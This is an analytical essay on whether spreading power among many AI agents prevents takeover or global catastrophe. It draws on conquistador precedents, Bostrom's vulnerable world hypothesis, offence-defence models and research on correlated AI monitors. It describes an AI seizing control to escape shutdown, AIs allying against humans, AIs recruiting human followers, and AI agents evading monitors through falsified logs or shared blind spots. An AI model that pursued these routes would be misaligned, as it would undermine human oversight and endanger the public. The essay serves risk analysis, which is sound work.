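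At least once in history, one region has gained an enormous lead over others. According to the Washington think tank CNAS (2021), Europe and India each had about a quarter of the world's manufacturing output in 1790, and China had about a third. By 1900, after the industrial revolution, Europe had 62 per cent, China 6 per cent and India less than 2 per cent. By 1914, Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 per cent of the world's land. This took over a century, but an AI that could speed up its own development might gain such a lead much faster.

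### Conquest with borrowed armies

A small force can also grow by recruiting. Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* that a small AI might take over the world without being stronger than everyone else combined. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and two years later he captured Tenochtitlán, the Aztec capital of more than 200,000 people. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took its emperor hostage. Between 1506 and 1513, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand men. The three commanders had better weapons than their opponents, but not overwhelmingly better, and some of Afonso's enemies had more cannons. Kokotajlo, who says he is not a historian, attributes the commanders' success to diplomacy and experience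 as well as technology.

All three depended on local allies. In the final assault on Tenochtitlán, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. Spaniards made up about 1 per cent of his army. Kokotajlo's talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* describes conquest as persuading people to obey, with each victory bringing more allies for the next battle. An AI could gain human followers in the same way.

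Cortés arrived in Mexico with a tiny share of its military power and obtained a large share before he conquered it. His case supports the idea that takeover needs a large share, but it is evidence against the second premise of the argument about shares, that an agent with a small share cannot get a large one.

Critics of Kokotajlo's essay, including Matthew Barnett, argued that he had underrated disease. Kokotajlo at first limited his claim to "times of chaos and disruption", then withdrew the limit after reading three history books. In the comments on the essay, he points out that smallpox reached Mexico only after Cortés had begun his conquest, and that it also killed Cortés's allies. Afonso succeeded without any plague, but he wanted only ports. Pizarro took a whole empire after arriving during both an epidemic and a civil war, so disruption may still matter a great deal when the aim is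 to rule.

Another criticism comes from a commenter on the talk, who cites the book *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* and points out that the peoples of Mexico were hostile to one another and looked for allies against the strongest local power. Weaker parties in a multipolar world often combine against the strongest one, which usually protects against takeover. In Mexico it helped the Spanish take over, because they seemed less dangerous than the Aztecs. Agents or governments that united against the leading AI company could likewise underestimate a smaller one and help it seize power.

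Kokotajlo's examples are also unusual. He estimates that perhaps half a dozen to a dozen other expeditions wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or similar causes. No empire has covered the whole world. He attributes this partly to distance, language barriers and the difficulty of keeping a large group together. Copies of one AI that shared goals and could communicate instantly might have less trouble with all three.

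### An alliance against humans

Humans could lose power even if no single agent seized it. European states colonised most of the world even though they were rivals. Kokotajlo expects that AIs could likewise conquer the world while competing fiercely with each other.

Suppose humans and the AIs loyal to them hold 40 per cent of all resources, and each of three misaligned agents (agents that do not share human values) holds 20 per cent. An agent acting alone would face opponents holding 80 per cent. If the three acted together, they would hold 60 per cent against 40, and they could divide whatever they seized.

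Agents that joined forces to seize power would first have to agree on how to divide the winnings. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein draw on Fearon's work on why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off than a settlement would. States may hide or exaggerate their strength, and they may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain. Both problems could arise within an alliance of agents. An agent that has promised to accept a third of the winnings might gain by attacking its partners once the humans are beaten. If it cares only about the average amount it ends up with, it will break the promise whenever its chance of taking everything is above one in three. A partner that expects to lose that fight has a reason not to join the alliance, and perhaps a reason to warn the humans.

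This reply is weaker if the agents prefer a guaranteed third of the resources to a gamble on getting them all. For example, if an agent's satisfaction grows with the square root of its resources, betrayal is worthwhile only if it has at least a 58 per cent chance of total victory. Agents might also find ways to make promises binding, perhaps by inspecting one another's code. Rendall and colleagues note that AGI might allow countries to make binding promises. Even an alliance that is sure to collapse could last long enough to defeat the humans. The Spaniards who seized the Inca empire later fought a civil war, but the Incas did not regain the empire.

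AIs' skill at making agreements therefore both strengthens and weakens the case for a multipolar world. Without that skill, they may fight ruinous wars with humans caught between them, but they can use it to exclude humans as well as to keep the peace. Humans are safest if the AIs can strike bargains and enough of them want humans included.

Thompson (2025) argues in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* that competition might lead even misaligned AIs to restrain themselves. If people can move from one superintelligence's territory to another's, an AI that takes too much from them loses their future output to its rivals. This protection requires people to produce something the AIs want and to be free to leave, and the AIs could remove it by agreeing not to compete. In Thompson's model, a single superintelligence that people cannot escape may still leave them part of what they produce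 if it is patient enough to value future output, but they are worse off than under competition.

### One agent with a reason to fight

An agent may not need allies if it is willing to start a conflict alone. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that earns a reward of 1 in every period until humans shut it down. It can instead seize control, after which nobody can shut it down, but doing so deducts a one-off amount *C* from its reward. Suppose the chance of a shutdown is 1 per cent per period and the AI values each period's reward 1 per cent less than the one before. Cooperating is then worth about 50 to it and seizing control is worth 99 − *C*, so it prefers to seize control if *C* is below about 49. Saklakov argues that if an AI would lose nothing by fighting, no stable peace is possible, because humans who understood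 its incentives would try to shut it down first.

In January 2026, Saklakov extended this to groups in what he calls the multi-agent instability conjecture. If even one of several advanced AIs would lose nothing by trying to seize power, it could destabilise the whole group, because its attack would force others into the conflict. He has not proved this and leaves the formal analysis of several agents to future work.

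His model also assumes that an attempt to seize control always succeeds, which contradicts the argument from small shares. If a failed attempt ends in shutdown, the AI in the example needs at least a 51 per cent chance of success for fighting to be worthwhile, even if *C* is zero. An agent with a thousandth of the world's resources would normally have a far lower chance.

But rivals can also give an agent more reason to fight. Suppose competition raises its chance of being shut down or destroyed to 10 per cent per period. Cooperating is then worth only about 9, and fighting becomes worthwhile at a 9 or 10 per cent chance of success. There could therefore be more takeover attempts in a world with many agents, even though each would be less likely to succeed.

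### Ruling and destroying

A failed takeover attempt can still kill a great many people. To rule, an agent has to survive the conflict, defeat or win over everyone else, preserve the computers and power stations it needs, and keep control for years afterwards. An agent trying only to destroy, or indifferent to what it destroys, needs none of this. Many rival agents are therefore a serious obstacle to conquest, but they offer much less protection against a harm that spreads by itself once an agent has started it.

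According to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon expects the nuclear powers to remain vulnerable to one another's weapons, which would keep any of them from ruling the rest. But he also warns that AGI could put weapons of mass destruction into many more hands.

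## Which technologies would let a small agent do global harm?

The resources an agent needs to cause mass destruction depend on the technology it uses. Nuclear weapons have so far required the resources of a state, but future weapons of mass destruction might not.

### Bostrom's urn

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, and Bostrom thinks this is luck, because our technology policy has not been particularly careful or wise.

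Bostrom's main example is an altered history of the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Scientists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. In 2018 only nine states had nuclear weapons and, as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group or other non-state actor had ever had one. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He argues that Szilard could hardly have persuaded his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why. If the government had closed every physics department, the dismissed students would have tried to guess the reason, and scientists abroad would have discovered the secret anyway. After bombs had destroyed a few cities, governments might have been willing to confiscate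 batteries, but some people would already have hidden theirs.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. This is his name for a world order with three features, all of which he finds in the present one:

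- States cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or a small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- Countries have no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many want money, power or comfort, and a few, the *apocalyptic residual*, would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

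Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it kills at least 15 per cent of the world's population or cuts world GDP by more than half for over a decade. In a world of 8 billion people, 15 per cent is 1.2 billion. The two world wars and the Spanish flu combined killed less than half that share of the population. The Great Depression probably cut world GDP by no more than 15 per cent, and most of the loss was temporary. Bostrom's death threshold is hundreds of times higher than the several million deaths that count as global harm, so a technology could let a small agent do global harm without making the world vulnerable in his sense.

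He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks the evidence makes it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### A city each, or billions at once

In the altered history, which Bostrom calls "easy nukes", one person can destroy a city but probably not civilisation, because building hundreds of bombs and taking them to hundreds of cities without getting caught would still be very hard. The devastation comes from many people attacking, who would not need to know one another or agree on anything. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an "apocalyptic residual" that no punishment would deter. In a world of 8 billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. If each of them killed 150,000 people with one bomb, 1.2 billion would die.

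None of the 8,000 would have caused global harm alone. Civilisation could therefore collapse even if no single agent could do global harm. Adding agents would increase the danger if each could afford a bomb. If a billion AI agents joined the 8 billion people, and one in a million of the AI agents was also willing to attack, there would be another 1,000 attackers.

Bostrom then considers a bomb that is harder to build. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people must work for a year to produce one bulky device of a few kilotons. He thinks most cities might escape destruction, so this might not count as a civilisational vulnerability, although well-resourced terrorist groups would become much more dangerous. In "moderately easy bio-doom", the same kind of team also needs a year, but it produces a biological agent that can kill billions of people after a single release. Bostrom expects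 this would probably destroy civilisation within a few years, because only one team in the world has to succeed.

If the bio-doom project costs 100,000 dollars for each of its five team members, including equipment, the total is 500,000 dollars, or one two-hundred-millionth of the world's annual output. If a million agents divided that output equally, each would have 100 million dollars, enough for 200 such projects, so the division would not stop any of them from doing global harm. To keep every agent from affording even one project, the output would have to be divided equally among more than 200 million agents that never pooled their money.

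Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want to attack might reduce the risk from such technologies by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive a new one would be. If a technology lets an average person kill at least a million people, he considers it about equally likely that the number is a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. That range covers about four tenfold steps. Halving the number of attackers offsets only a doubling in destructiveness, which is 0.3 of a step (the base-10 logarithm of 2), so it decides whether civilisation survives in about 7.5 per cent of cases.

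The same arithmetic applies to AI agents if their faults are independent. A training method that halved the fraction of agents willing to attack would help but leave most of the danger in place. Developers can also build agents so that none of them has a motive to attack, which is not possible with humans. But a hidden fault in one popular model could add millions of willing attackers at once.

Bostrom also expects that a black ball might require special equipment and expertise for the first several years, so that only people in a particular kind of laboratory could misuse it. Screening those people would reduce the risk and give society time to prepare. Restricting materials can work for longer if they are rare, like enriched uranium, but not if they are already everywhere, like glass.

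Some of the vulnerabilities Bostrom describes need no attacker. Many people may each have a reason to do something slightly damaging, such as emitting carbon in a world where the climate is several times more sensitive than ours. Dividing power among more agents does nothing to prevent this. An agent could also cause a catastrophe by accident, by running an experiment whose effects it had miscalculated. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and his colleagues calculated, correctly, that it would not. In 1954 American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test would have a yield of 6 megatons, but the yield was 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Bostrom says we were lucky that the mistake was in the Castle Bravo calculation and not the one about the atmosphere.

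In the opposite case, which Bostrom calls a "safe first strike", the danger comes from actors with large shares of power. A few very powerful states could each destroy their rivals, and each would be safest if it attacked first.

### Harm that copies itself

The five people in the bio-doom case can kill far more people than the five bomb-makers because a pathogen reproduces. The bomb-makers have to pay for each new bomb, but a pathogen or a computer worm uses its victims' bodies or machines to make more copies at no further cost to the attacker.

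Suppose each infected person or computer infects *m* others on average. If *m* is less than 1, the outbreak dies out after a total of about 1/(1 − *m*) cases for each one the attacker started. With *m* at 0.5, 100 initial cases lead to about 200 in all, and 1,000 lead to about 2,000. An attacker with a tenth of the resources therefore does about a tenth of the harm.

If *m* is greater than 1, an outbreak that gets going continues to grow until it runs short of new victims or until defenders bring *m* below 1, for instance with vaccines or software updates. Its final size therefore depends mostly on the victims and the defences, and more resources mainly give the attacker a head start. If the number of infected computers doubles every hour, one computer becomes 47 million in about 25½ hours, and an attacker who begins with ten gets there only 3 hours and 20 minutes sooner. Extra resources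 can still help because some outbreaks die out by chance, and an attacker with more resources can start several.

A worm called ILOVEYOU infected an estimated 47 million computers in May 2000, according to Nextgov's *Love bloomed amid bureacracy* (2000). It spread around the world by email in a day and deleted picture and sound files. Investigators in the Philippines concentrated on two students at a computer school, the Oklahoma broadcaster News On 6 reported. The broadcaster also gave damage estimates from 6 billion dollars worldwide to more than 15 billion, a figure that a congresswoman attributed to the insurance market Lloyd's of London. The reference publisher EBSCO gives a range of 3 to 15 billion dollars and notes that the exact amount is hard to assess because most of it was the cost of labour to remove the virus.

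If the suspicion was right, two students with almost no resources cost other people billions of dollars. But the damage averaged between 64 and 320 dollars for each of 47 million computers, and even the highest estimate of the total was less than a thousandth of the world's output that year. ILOVEYOU is good evidence that a tiny actor can reach a great many victims, but much weaker evidence that it can seriously harm each of them.

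In 2018, the White House blamed a large actor, the Russian military, for NotPetya, the costliest known cyberattack at the time. The malicious software caused billions of dollars of damage in 2017. The shipping company Maersk alone lost $300 million, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). Attackers with more resources may therefore still do more damage, even when spreading the software takes no extra resources.

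NotPetya also did damage far from its intended target. The White House described it as part of an effort to destabilise Ukraine, and the security company ESET estimated that 80 per cent of the damage was there, but the attack also hit ports and companies around the world. An attacker with something to lose has a reason to avoid a weapon that may spread to its own side, but this doesn't deter the apocalyptic residual, the people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

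### One flaw in many systems

The ILOVEYOU worm harmed only people who used Microsoft Windows, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2000), testimony by the GAO, the United States Congress's audit office. Windows was a *shared dependency*, meaning software, hardware or infrastructure that very many systems rely on, so that one flaw affects them all. Windows was so popular that the worm had tens of millions of potential victims.

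The cost of finding a software flaw does not depend on how many people it affects. If an attacker spends 1 million dollars finding a flaw in an accounting program, the search costs 1,000 dollars per victim if the program has 1,000 users, and one cent if it has 100 million. This remains true when power is divided among many attackers. Dividing the users among unrelated programs does limit the harm from a single flaw. If ten such programs had equal shares of the market, one flaw would expose only a tenth of the users, and an attacker would have to find ten flaws to reach them all.

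Cryptography is among the most widely shared dependencies, because banks, messaging services and software updates all rely on a few algorithms. In December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics, so even a perfect implementation of an affected algorithm has them.

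The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards, newer algorithms from the US standards agency NIST that are meant to withstand quantum computers. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and are withholding their methods. They had planned to move their own systems to the newer standards over several years but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. Three days earlier, the NSA (the US agency that breaks codes and protects sensitive government networks) and two other agencies had also said that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat".

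Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it and said it would remain "the domain of national security". He added that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 per cent of internet traffic in the UK.

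The finding is therefore strong evidence that AI can find flaws in systems that much of the world depends on, but not that a small agent can find or exploit them. Two of the richest AI companies found these flaws with models nobody else could use, and Whitehouse's remark suggests that exploiting them may take a state's resources. Because the methods are secret, outsiders cannot estimate the threshold cost.

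But that cost could fall. If two companies found weaknesses separately, others with similar models may do so too, and the joint statement notes that American laboratories are not the only ones. Anyone who obtained a finished attack method could also skip the research, although using the method might still require a lot of computing power.

AI's ability to find such flaws seems to be improving quickly. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, described improved attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use. Less than five months later, the companies announced weaknesses in algorithms that people rely on.

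A shared dependency can also make repairs easier. Whitehouse said that people who use reputable online services and devices that update automatically would get the new protection without doing anything. Organisations with older equipment will take longer, and under Britain's timetable the highest-priority systems have until the end of 2030. Bostrom says a vulnerability opens when someone discovers a dangerous method and closes when protection becomes affordable. Each system that still uses the affected algorithms stays vulnerable until its owner replaces them.

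If almost everyone adopts the same few replacement algorithms, a practical flaw in one of them would again affect almost everyone. Martin reports that Anthropic published separate research that week describing a theoretical attack on the newer standards. The attack would require a quantum computer.

### The record of small attackers

The security expert Schneier (2017) argues in *Are We Becoming More Moral Faster Than We're Becoming More Dangerous?* that a single attacker or small group can do more damage than ever before, because more powerful technology makes guns, explosives and malicious software more harmful.

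The technology writer Kevin Kelly takes the opposite view in *Myth of the Lone Villain*, a 2012 essay in The Technium that he later updated to cover AI. He proposes that a person working alone today can kill no more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. Weapons experts told him that one person could kill several hundred people at most, and the numbers were similar for old and new methods.

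Kelly suspects the same may be true of teams, measured by deaths per person involved. On 11 September 2001, 19 hijackers killed about 3,000 people, or roughly 150 each, and the figure is lower if planners and supporters are included. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people, and the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed between 100,000 and 400,000, or about one to three per worker.

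But deaths per worker is a poor measure of what a small agent could do. Most of the 130,000 workers were needed to develop the bomb and produce its material, and a thief who stole a finished bomb would have needed far fewer helpers. A reader of the economist Robin Hanson's blog similarly objected to cost comparisons in general, because thieves do not pay what it cost to build a weapon. The cost of stealing a weapon can therefore be more relevant than the cost of producing it.

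Kelly also counts only deaths. The financial damage a small actor can do has clearly grown, since nobody in 1800 could have cost tens of millions of strangers billions of dollars in a day.

Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* quotes a finding by Anders Sandberg, then a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford. Sandberg plotted the military historian Trevor Dupuy's index of weapons' lethality. The index rose faster and faster up to the hydrogen bomb, but when he divided it by cost, nuclear weapons scored about the same as the AK-47 rifle. He noted that heavier weapons also need large support teams, and wrote, "I have not found any strong trend in small actor damage."

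If a dollar spent on rifles buys about as much lethality as a dollar spent on nuclear weapons, harm is roughly proportional to resources, and an agent with a millionth of the money could do about a millionth of the harm. This is probably the best historical support for the idea that limiting each agent to a small share of resources keeps people safe.

The index is a weak basis for that conclusion, though. *Cost and Lethality*, published by The Dupuy Institute, which continues Dupuy's work, reprints a 2001 comment describing a version of the index as a scoring system for a combat model that is not really intended for use outside it. The commenter had never seen an analysis that compared lethality with cost, and he thought a proper one would have to include transport, supplies, training and intelligence.

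The index also rates weapons by their range, rate of fire, accuracy, radius of effect and mobility. It has no term for self-replication, so it leaves out the technologies whose harm depends least on spending. It does not measure how many people actually die. The institute notes that over the past 400 years weapons have become more lethal while the proportion of soldiers lost in combat has fallen, apparently because armies spread out.

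Hanson is sceptical of warnings that individuals and small groups can do more and more damage with guns, bombs, germs, hacking and so on. He has yet to see a data series that shows such a trend for any of them.

A flat trend in the harm done by small actors is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks the danger is already growing steadily. It is less of a problem for Bostrom's argument, because a single discovery could suddenly make a catastrophe easier to cause. If causing global harm takes a minimum level of capability, small actors may do almost no harm until one of them reaches it, so we would expect a flat trend beforehand.

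Hanson also worries about making policy for extreme cases. Bostrom argues that only very effective surveillance could protect civilisation from something like easy nukes, and imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones that AI monitors. He acknowledges that this could make oppression more likely but leaves most of the drawbacks for others to discuss. Hanson objects that anyone analysing new reasons for stronger government should also look for new dangers from it. He adds that weighing one unlikely disaster against another may be very hard, and suggests improving the quality of government first.

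The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is evidence both that an apocalyptic residual exists and that mass killing is difficult. Bostrom describes the cult as well-resourced and says that it tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. Its 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway injured thousands of people but killed fewer than 20, which is several hundred thousand times too few to count as global harm.

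Al-Qaeda also sought nuclear and biological weapons and never killed on that scale. But two failures are weak evidence about the chance of success. If each such group had a one-in-three chance, two groups would still both fail 44 per cent of the time. Aum also had only the knowledge and equipment of the 1990s. Its failure suggests that it could not meet the threshold cost by the routes it tried, but that cost may have fallen since.

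### How much a safe record can prove

Bostrom's answer to the historical record is that each invention is a new draw from the urn. A long safe record is good evidence that the next invention will be safe, but poor evidence that the next thousand all will be. Suppose people have drawn 1,000 important inventions, none of them black, and that before the first draw they considered every possible proportion of black balls, from none to all, equally likely. The chance that the next ball is black is then 1 in 1,002, but the chance of at least one black ball in the next 1,000 draws is 1,000/2,001, or about 50 per cent.

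The result depends heavily on what people believed at the start. If they thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the urn held no black balls, and spread the other 50 per cent evenly as before, the same safe record would reduce the chance of a black ball in the next 1,000 draws to about 0.05 per cent. The record alone cannot show which starting belief is more reasonable.

Both calculations assume that future inventions are like past ones. Bostrom himself says the simple urn is misleading, and suggests imagining balls with different textures that give some clue to their colour. An inventor can often tell beforehand whether a technology would reproduce itself or need rare materials. The safe history of the printing press and the steam engine is weak evidence about a technology for designing organisms, because neither machine could spread by itself from person to person.

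Survivors may also have a distorted view of the past, since nobody would be left to study a catastrophe that killed everyone. This is a smaller problem for devastation as Bostrom defines it, because an event that killed 15 per cent of the world's population would leave survivors who knew about it.

Scholars disagree about how much luck it took to avoid nuclear war during the Cold War, even though the period is well documented. Bostrom cites an estimate, based on near misses, that the United States and the Soviet Union had less than a 50 per cent chance of avoiding it. He also notes that prominent scholars such as Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller think the probability of war was always very low.

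If defenders of Bostrom's hypothesis attributed every safe year to luck, no amount of history could count against it, and they would have little reason to be confident in it. Evidence about particular technologies is more useful. The long absence of nuclear terrorism is fairly good evidence that nuclear weapons are hard for small groups to obtain, partly because there is a known physical reason why they would be. But it is almost no evidence about how hard it would be to make a pathogen that could kill billions.

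### When AI replaces the helpers

Kelly qualifies his claim with "so far", and he gives two reasons why technology has not made lone killers more deadly. Killing a great many people is complicated, so it takes a team. And the more people a killer has to recruit, the more of them will resist. He thinks a lethal engineered virus could be created, but "not by one person", because it would take many clever people and a lot of money.

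AI agents could weaken both obstacles. An agent that can do skilled work can run many copies of itself, and the copies need no persuading if they share its goals, whereas a human accomplice may lose courage or go to the police. Developers train AI models to refuse dangerous requests, so an agent may refuse to help an operator who wants to kill, but this doesn't help if the harmful goal is the agent's own.

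Kelly accepts that cheap superhuman AI might one day replace the hundreds of people a lone villain would otherwise need, but he replies that society could use the same AI to identify and block the attempt. His argument then relies on defenders, as Altman's did when Levy asked about Dr. Evil, and no longer on small actors being too weak to do great harm.

The success rate defenders need depends on the technology. If 8,000 people each tried to destroy a city with an easily made bomb, and defenders stopped 99 per cent of them, 80 bombs would still go off. If each bomb killed 150,000 people, the total would be 12 million deaths, a disaster that civilisation would probably survive. If the 8,000 were instead trying to release a pathogen that could kill billions, defenders would have to stop every one of them.

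## Can many defenders stop one attacker?

Sam Altman's hope that many AIs would stop the occasional bad one depends on defenders usually winning. The *offence-defence balance* is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with preventing the attack. It varies between kinds of conflict, so a society might defend its computers well and still have little protection against a new pathogen. The balance can also shift as both sides grow stronger, and cheaper AI strengthens both attackers and defenders.

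### When both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, describe the balance with a *contest success function*, *F*(*A*, *D*). This formula gives an attack's expected success when the attacker invests *A* and the defender invests *D*. Both investments are amounts of effort, money or troops.

Political scientists have often stated the balance between attack and defence as a single ratio. If a state has to spend 3 million dollars to overcome a neighbour that has spent 1 million, the ratio is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe object that this assumes the ratio is the same at every scale, so that 6 million would just overcome 2 million. A wall along half a border is almost useless because an attacker can walk round the end, but a wall twice as long closes the border. France fortified its border with Germany before the Second World War but left the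 Belgian border open, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France would plausibly have done better if both countries had had twice as much to spend.

In their model of an invasion, a defender has to guard ten points on a border without knowing where the attack will come. Each side can usefully deploy at most one unit of troops at any point, and each defending unit destroys two attacking ones. If both sides have one unit, the defender spreads it evenly, with a tenth at each point. The attacker sends everything to one point, loses 0.2 units and gets 0.8 through. If both sides have two units, 1.2 get through. But if both have five, the defender has half a unit at every point, which is enough to destroy the largest force that can attack there, and no attackers get through.

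The same pattern appears in their model of software. An attacker is looking for *zero-days*, flaws that the people who could fix them don't know about. If a program has *V* flaws and each unit of effort finds one of them at random, then

expected unpatched finds = min(*V*, *A*) × (*V* − min(*V*, *D*)) / *V*.

The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the chance that the defender has missed any particular one. The table shows the result for a program with ten flaws when both sides make the same effort.

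| Effort on each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Chance the defender missed each one | Expected unpatched finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 30% | 2.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

If better tools double everyone's effort from 2 to 4, the attacker's expected finds rise from 1.6 to 2.4. If they double it from 5 to 10, those finds fall to zero. A small improvement in AI could therefore make software less secure even though a large one would make it safer.

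The defender's effort also raises the effort an attacker needs before it can expect to find one unpatched flaw. In this program, the attacker needs an effort of *V*/(*V* − *D*), which is 1 if nobody is defending, 2 if the defender's effort is 5, and 10 if it is 9. If the defender's effort is 10, no amount of attacking effort is enough. Most of the protection comes only when the defender has found nearly all the flaws.

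The model assumes that the two sides find flaws independently of each other and that nobody adds new ones. Dropping the first assumption probably helps the defender. If both sides use similar AI tools, they are more likely to find the same flaws, and the defender can fix those. The second assumption is more doubtful, because programmers keep writing new code. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defence to win decisively only if defenders can find most flaws faster than new ones appear.

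### Why missile defence is different

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern, although it can also occur without them:

- Full protection works locally. If the defender has done everything possible at one point, an attack there achieves almost nothing. They call this local defence superiority.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully protect every point (defensive saturation).
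- With less investment, there is likely to be at least one point where the attacker is far enough ahead to do real damage (gap exploitation).
- The whole attack achieves something if it succeeds at any point, and almost nothing if it fails at all of them (aggregative success).

At first, more investment gives the attacker more strength to use against gaps in the defense. Eventually the defender closes all the gaps, and the attacker can no longer use the extra strength.

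Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Suppose a warship fires the same number of interceptors at each incoming missile. If each interceptor has a chance *P* of destroying its target, and each missile that survives has a chance *Q* of hitting the ship, then

expected hits = *Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*),

where *A* is the number of missiles and *D* the number of interceptors. Let *P* be 90 per cent and assume that every surviving missile hits. Ten missiles against ten interceptors give one hit on average, and 100 against 100 give ten. The number of hits keeps rising as both sides add weapons. To reverse this, the ship would have to fill the air with so many interceptors that nothing could pass, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible because the interceptors would get in one another's way. They think a defensive swarm of drones has a better chance, since drones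 can hover, coordinate and each deal with several attackers in turn.

Even so, a small attacker would have little hope against the ship. If nine interceptors each have an independent 90% chance of stopping a single missile, the missile gets through one time in a billion. Missile defence gets worse when both sides grow together, but dividing power is supposed to keep the attacker small and the defenders numerous. Success then depends mainly on whether the defenders act together and whether their failures are independent.

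### One attacker against nine defenders

Suppose ten agents each have one unit of effort, and all of them depend on the program with ten flaws. One agent turns on the others and finds a flaw. What happens next depends on how the other nine have organised themselves:

- If they divide the search so that nobody duplicates anyone else's work, and share what they find, they know nine of the ten flaws. The attacker expects 0.1 unpatched finds.
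- If they share their finds but each searches at random, they will often find the same flaw twice. The chance that all nine have missed the attacker's flaw is 0.9^9, so the attacker expects about 0.39.
- If each works alone and fixes only its own copy, the attacker expects 0.9 unpatched finds against any one of them, exactly as if the other eight did not exist.

In the last case the same flaw would work against an average of 8.1 of the nine. Defenders who don't share mostly add to the number of victims. Garfinkel and Dafoe count everyone with an interest in fixing the flaws as a single defender, so their model applies to many agents only if they cooperate.

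When the nine defenders do cooperate, they are as effective as one large agent with nine units of effort, and people do not have to trust such an agent. If the large agent were the attacker and faced a single small defender, it would expect 8.1 unpatched finds. If one of ten equal agents attacks and the other nine share their finds, the attacker can expect 0.1, whichever agent it is. This is the best case for dividing power among many agents, but it depends on the other nine staying loyal. If five of the ten had the same hidden fault and worked together against the other five, the faulty agents would expect 2.5 unpatched finds.

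Adding agents can also add attackers. If nine cooperating defenders leave one flaw unfixed, and each attacker has a 10 per cent chance of finding it, then with nine attackers searching independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 61 per cent.

### Defenders that make the same mistakes

The warship calculation assumed that the interceptors failed independently. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, examine what happens when the defenders are AI monitors with similar weaknesses. Both work at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, but write in a personal capacity.

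Suppose *N* monitors each estimate how dangerously an agent is behaving, and someone averages the estimates. The variance of the average, which measures how widely its errors spread, is proportional to

*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*,

where *r* is the correlation between any two monitors' errors. If *r* is zero, 100 monitors have a hundredth of one monitor's variance. If *r* is 0.3, they have 0.307 of it, so all 100 are worth about three independent monitors. Ten monitors with the same correlation are already worth 2.7, and a million are worth 3.3. Cutting the correlation to 0.1 would make the original 100 worth about nine. For defenders that already have many monitors, making the monitors less alike is far more useful than adding more.

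Errors become correlated when monitors rely on the same information. Nagaraj and Lee point out that if five monitors all read the same activity log, a falsified log misleads all five. A shared blind spot is worse. In one of their examples, every monitor counts the destructive changes a coding agent makes, but none checks what it is changing. The agent could switch from a disposable copy to the company's main code without changing the count, and adding more monitors of the same kind would not help detect the switch.

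Some of the monitors may be working for the attacker. Nagaraj and Lee cite a classic result in computer science that a group can reliably agree only if fewer than a third of its members are faulty, or fewer than half if members can prove who sent each message and all of them can communicate directly. Under the one-third limit, nine monitors can tolerate two traitors. Taking the median of the monitors' estimates instead of the average limits the damage a few liars can do, but it loses some of the information from honest monitors. If errors are independent and normally distributed, the median of 100 estimates is about as accurate as the average of 64.

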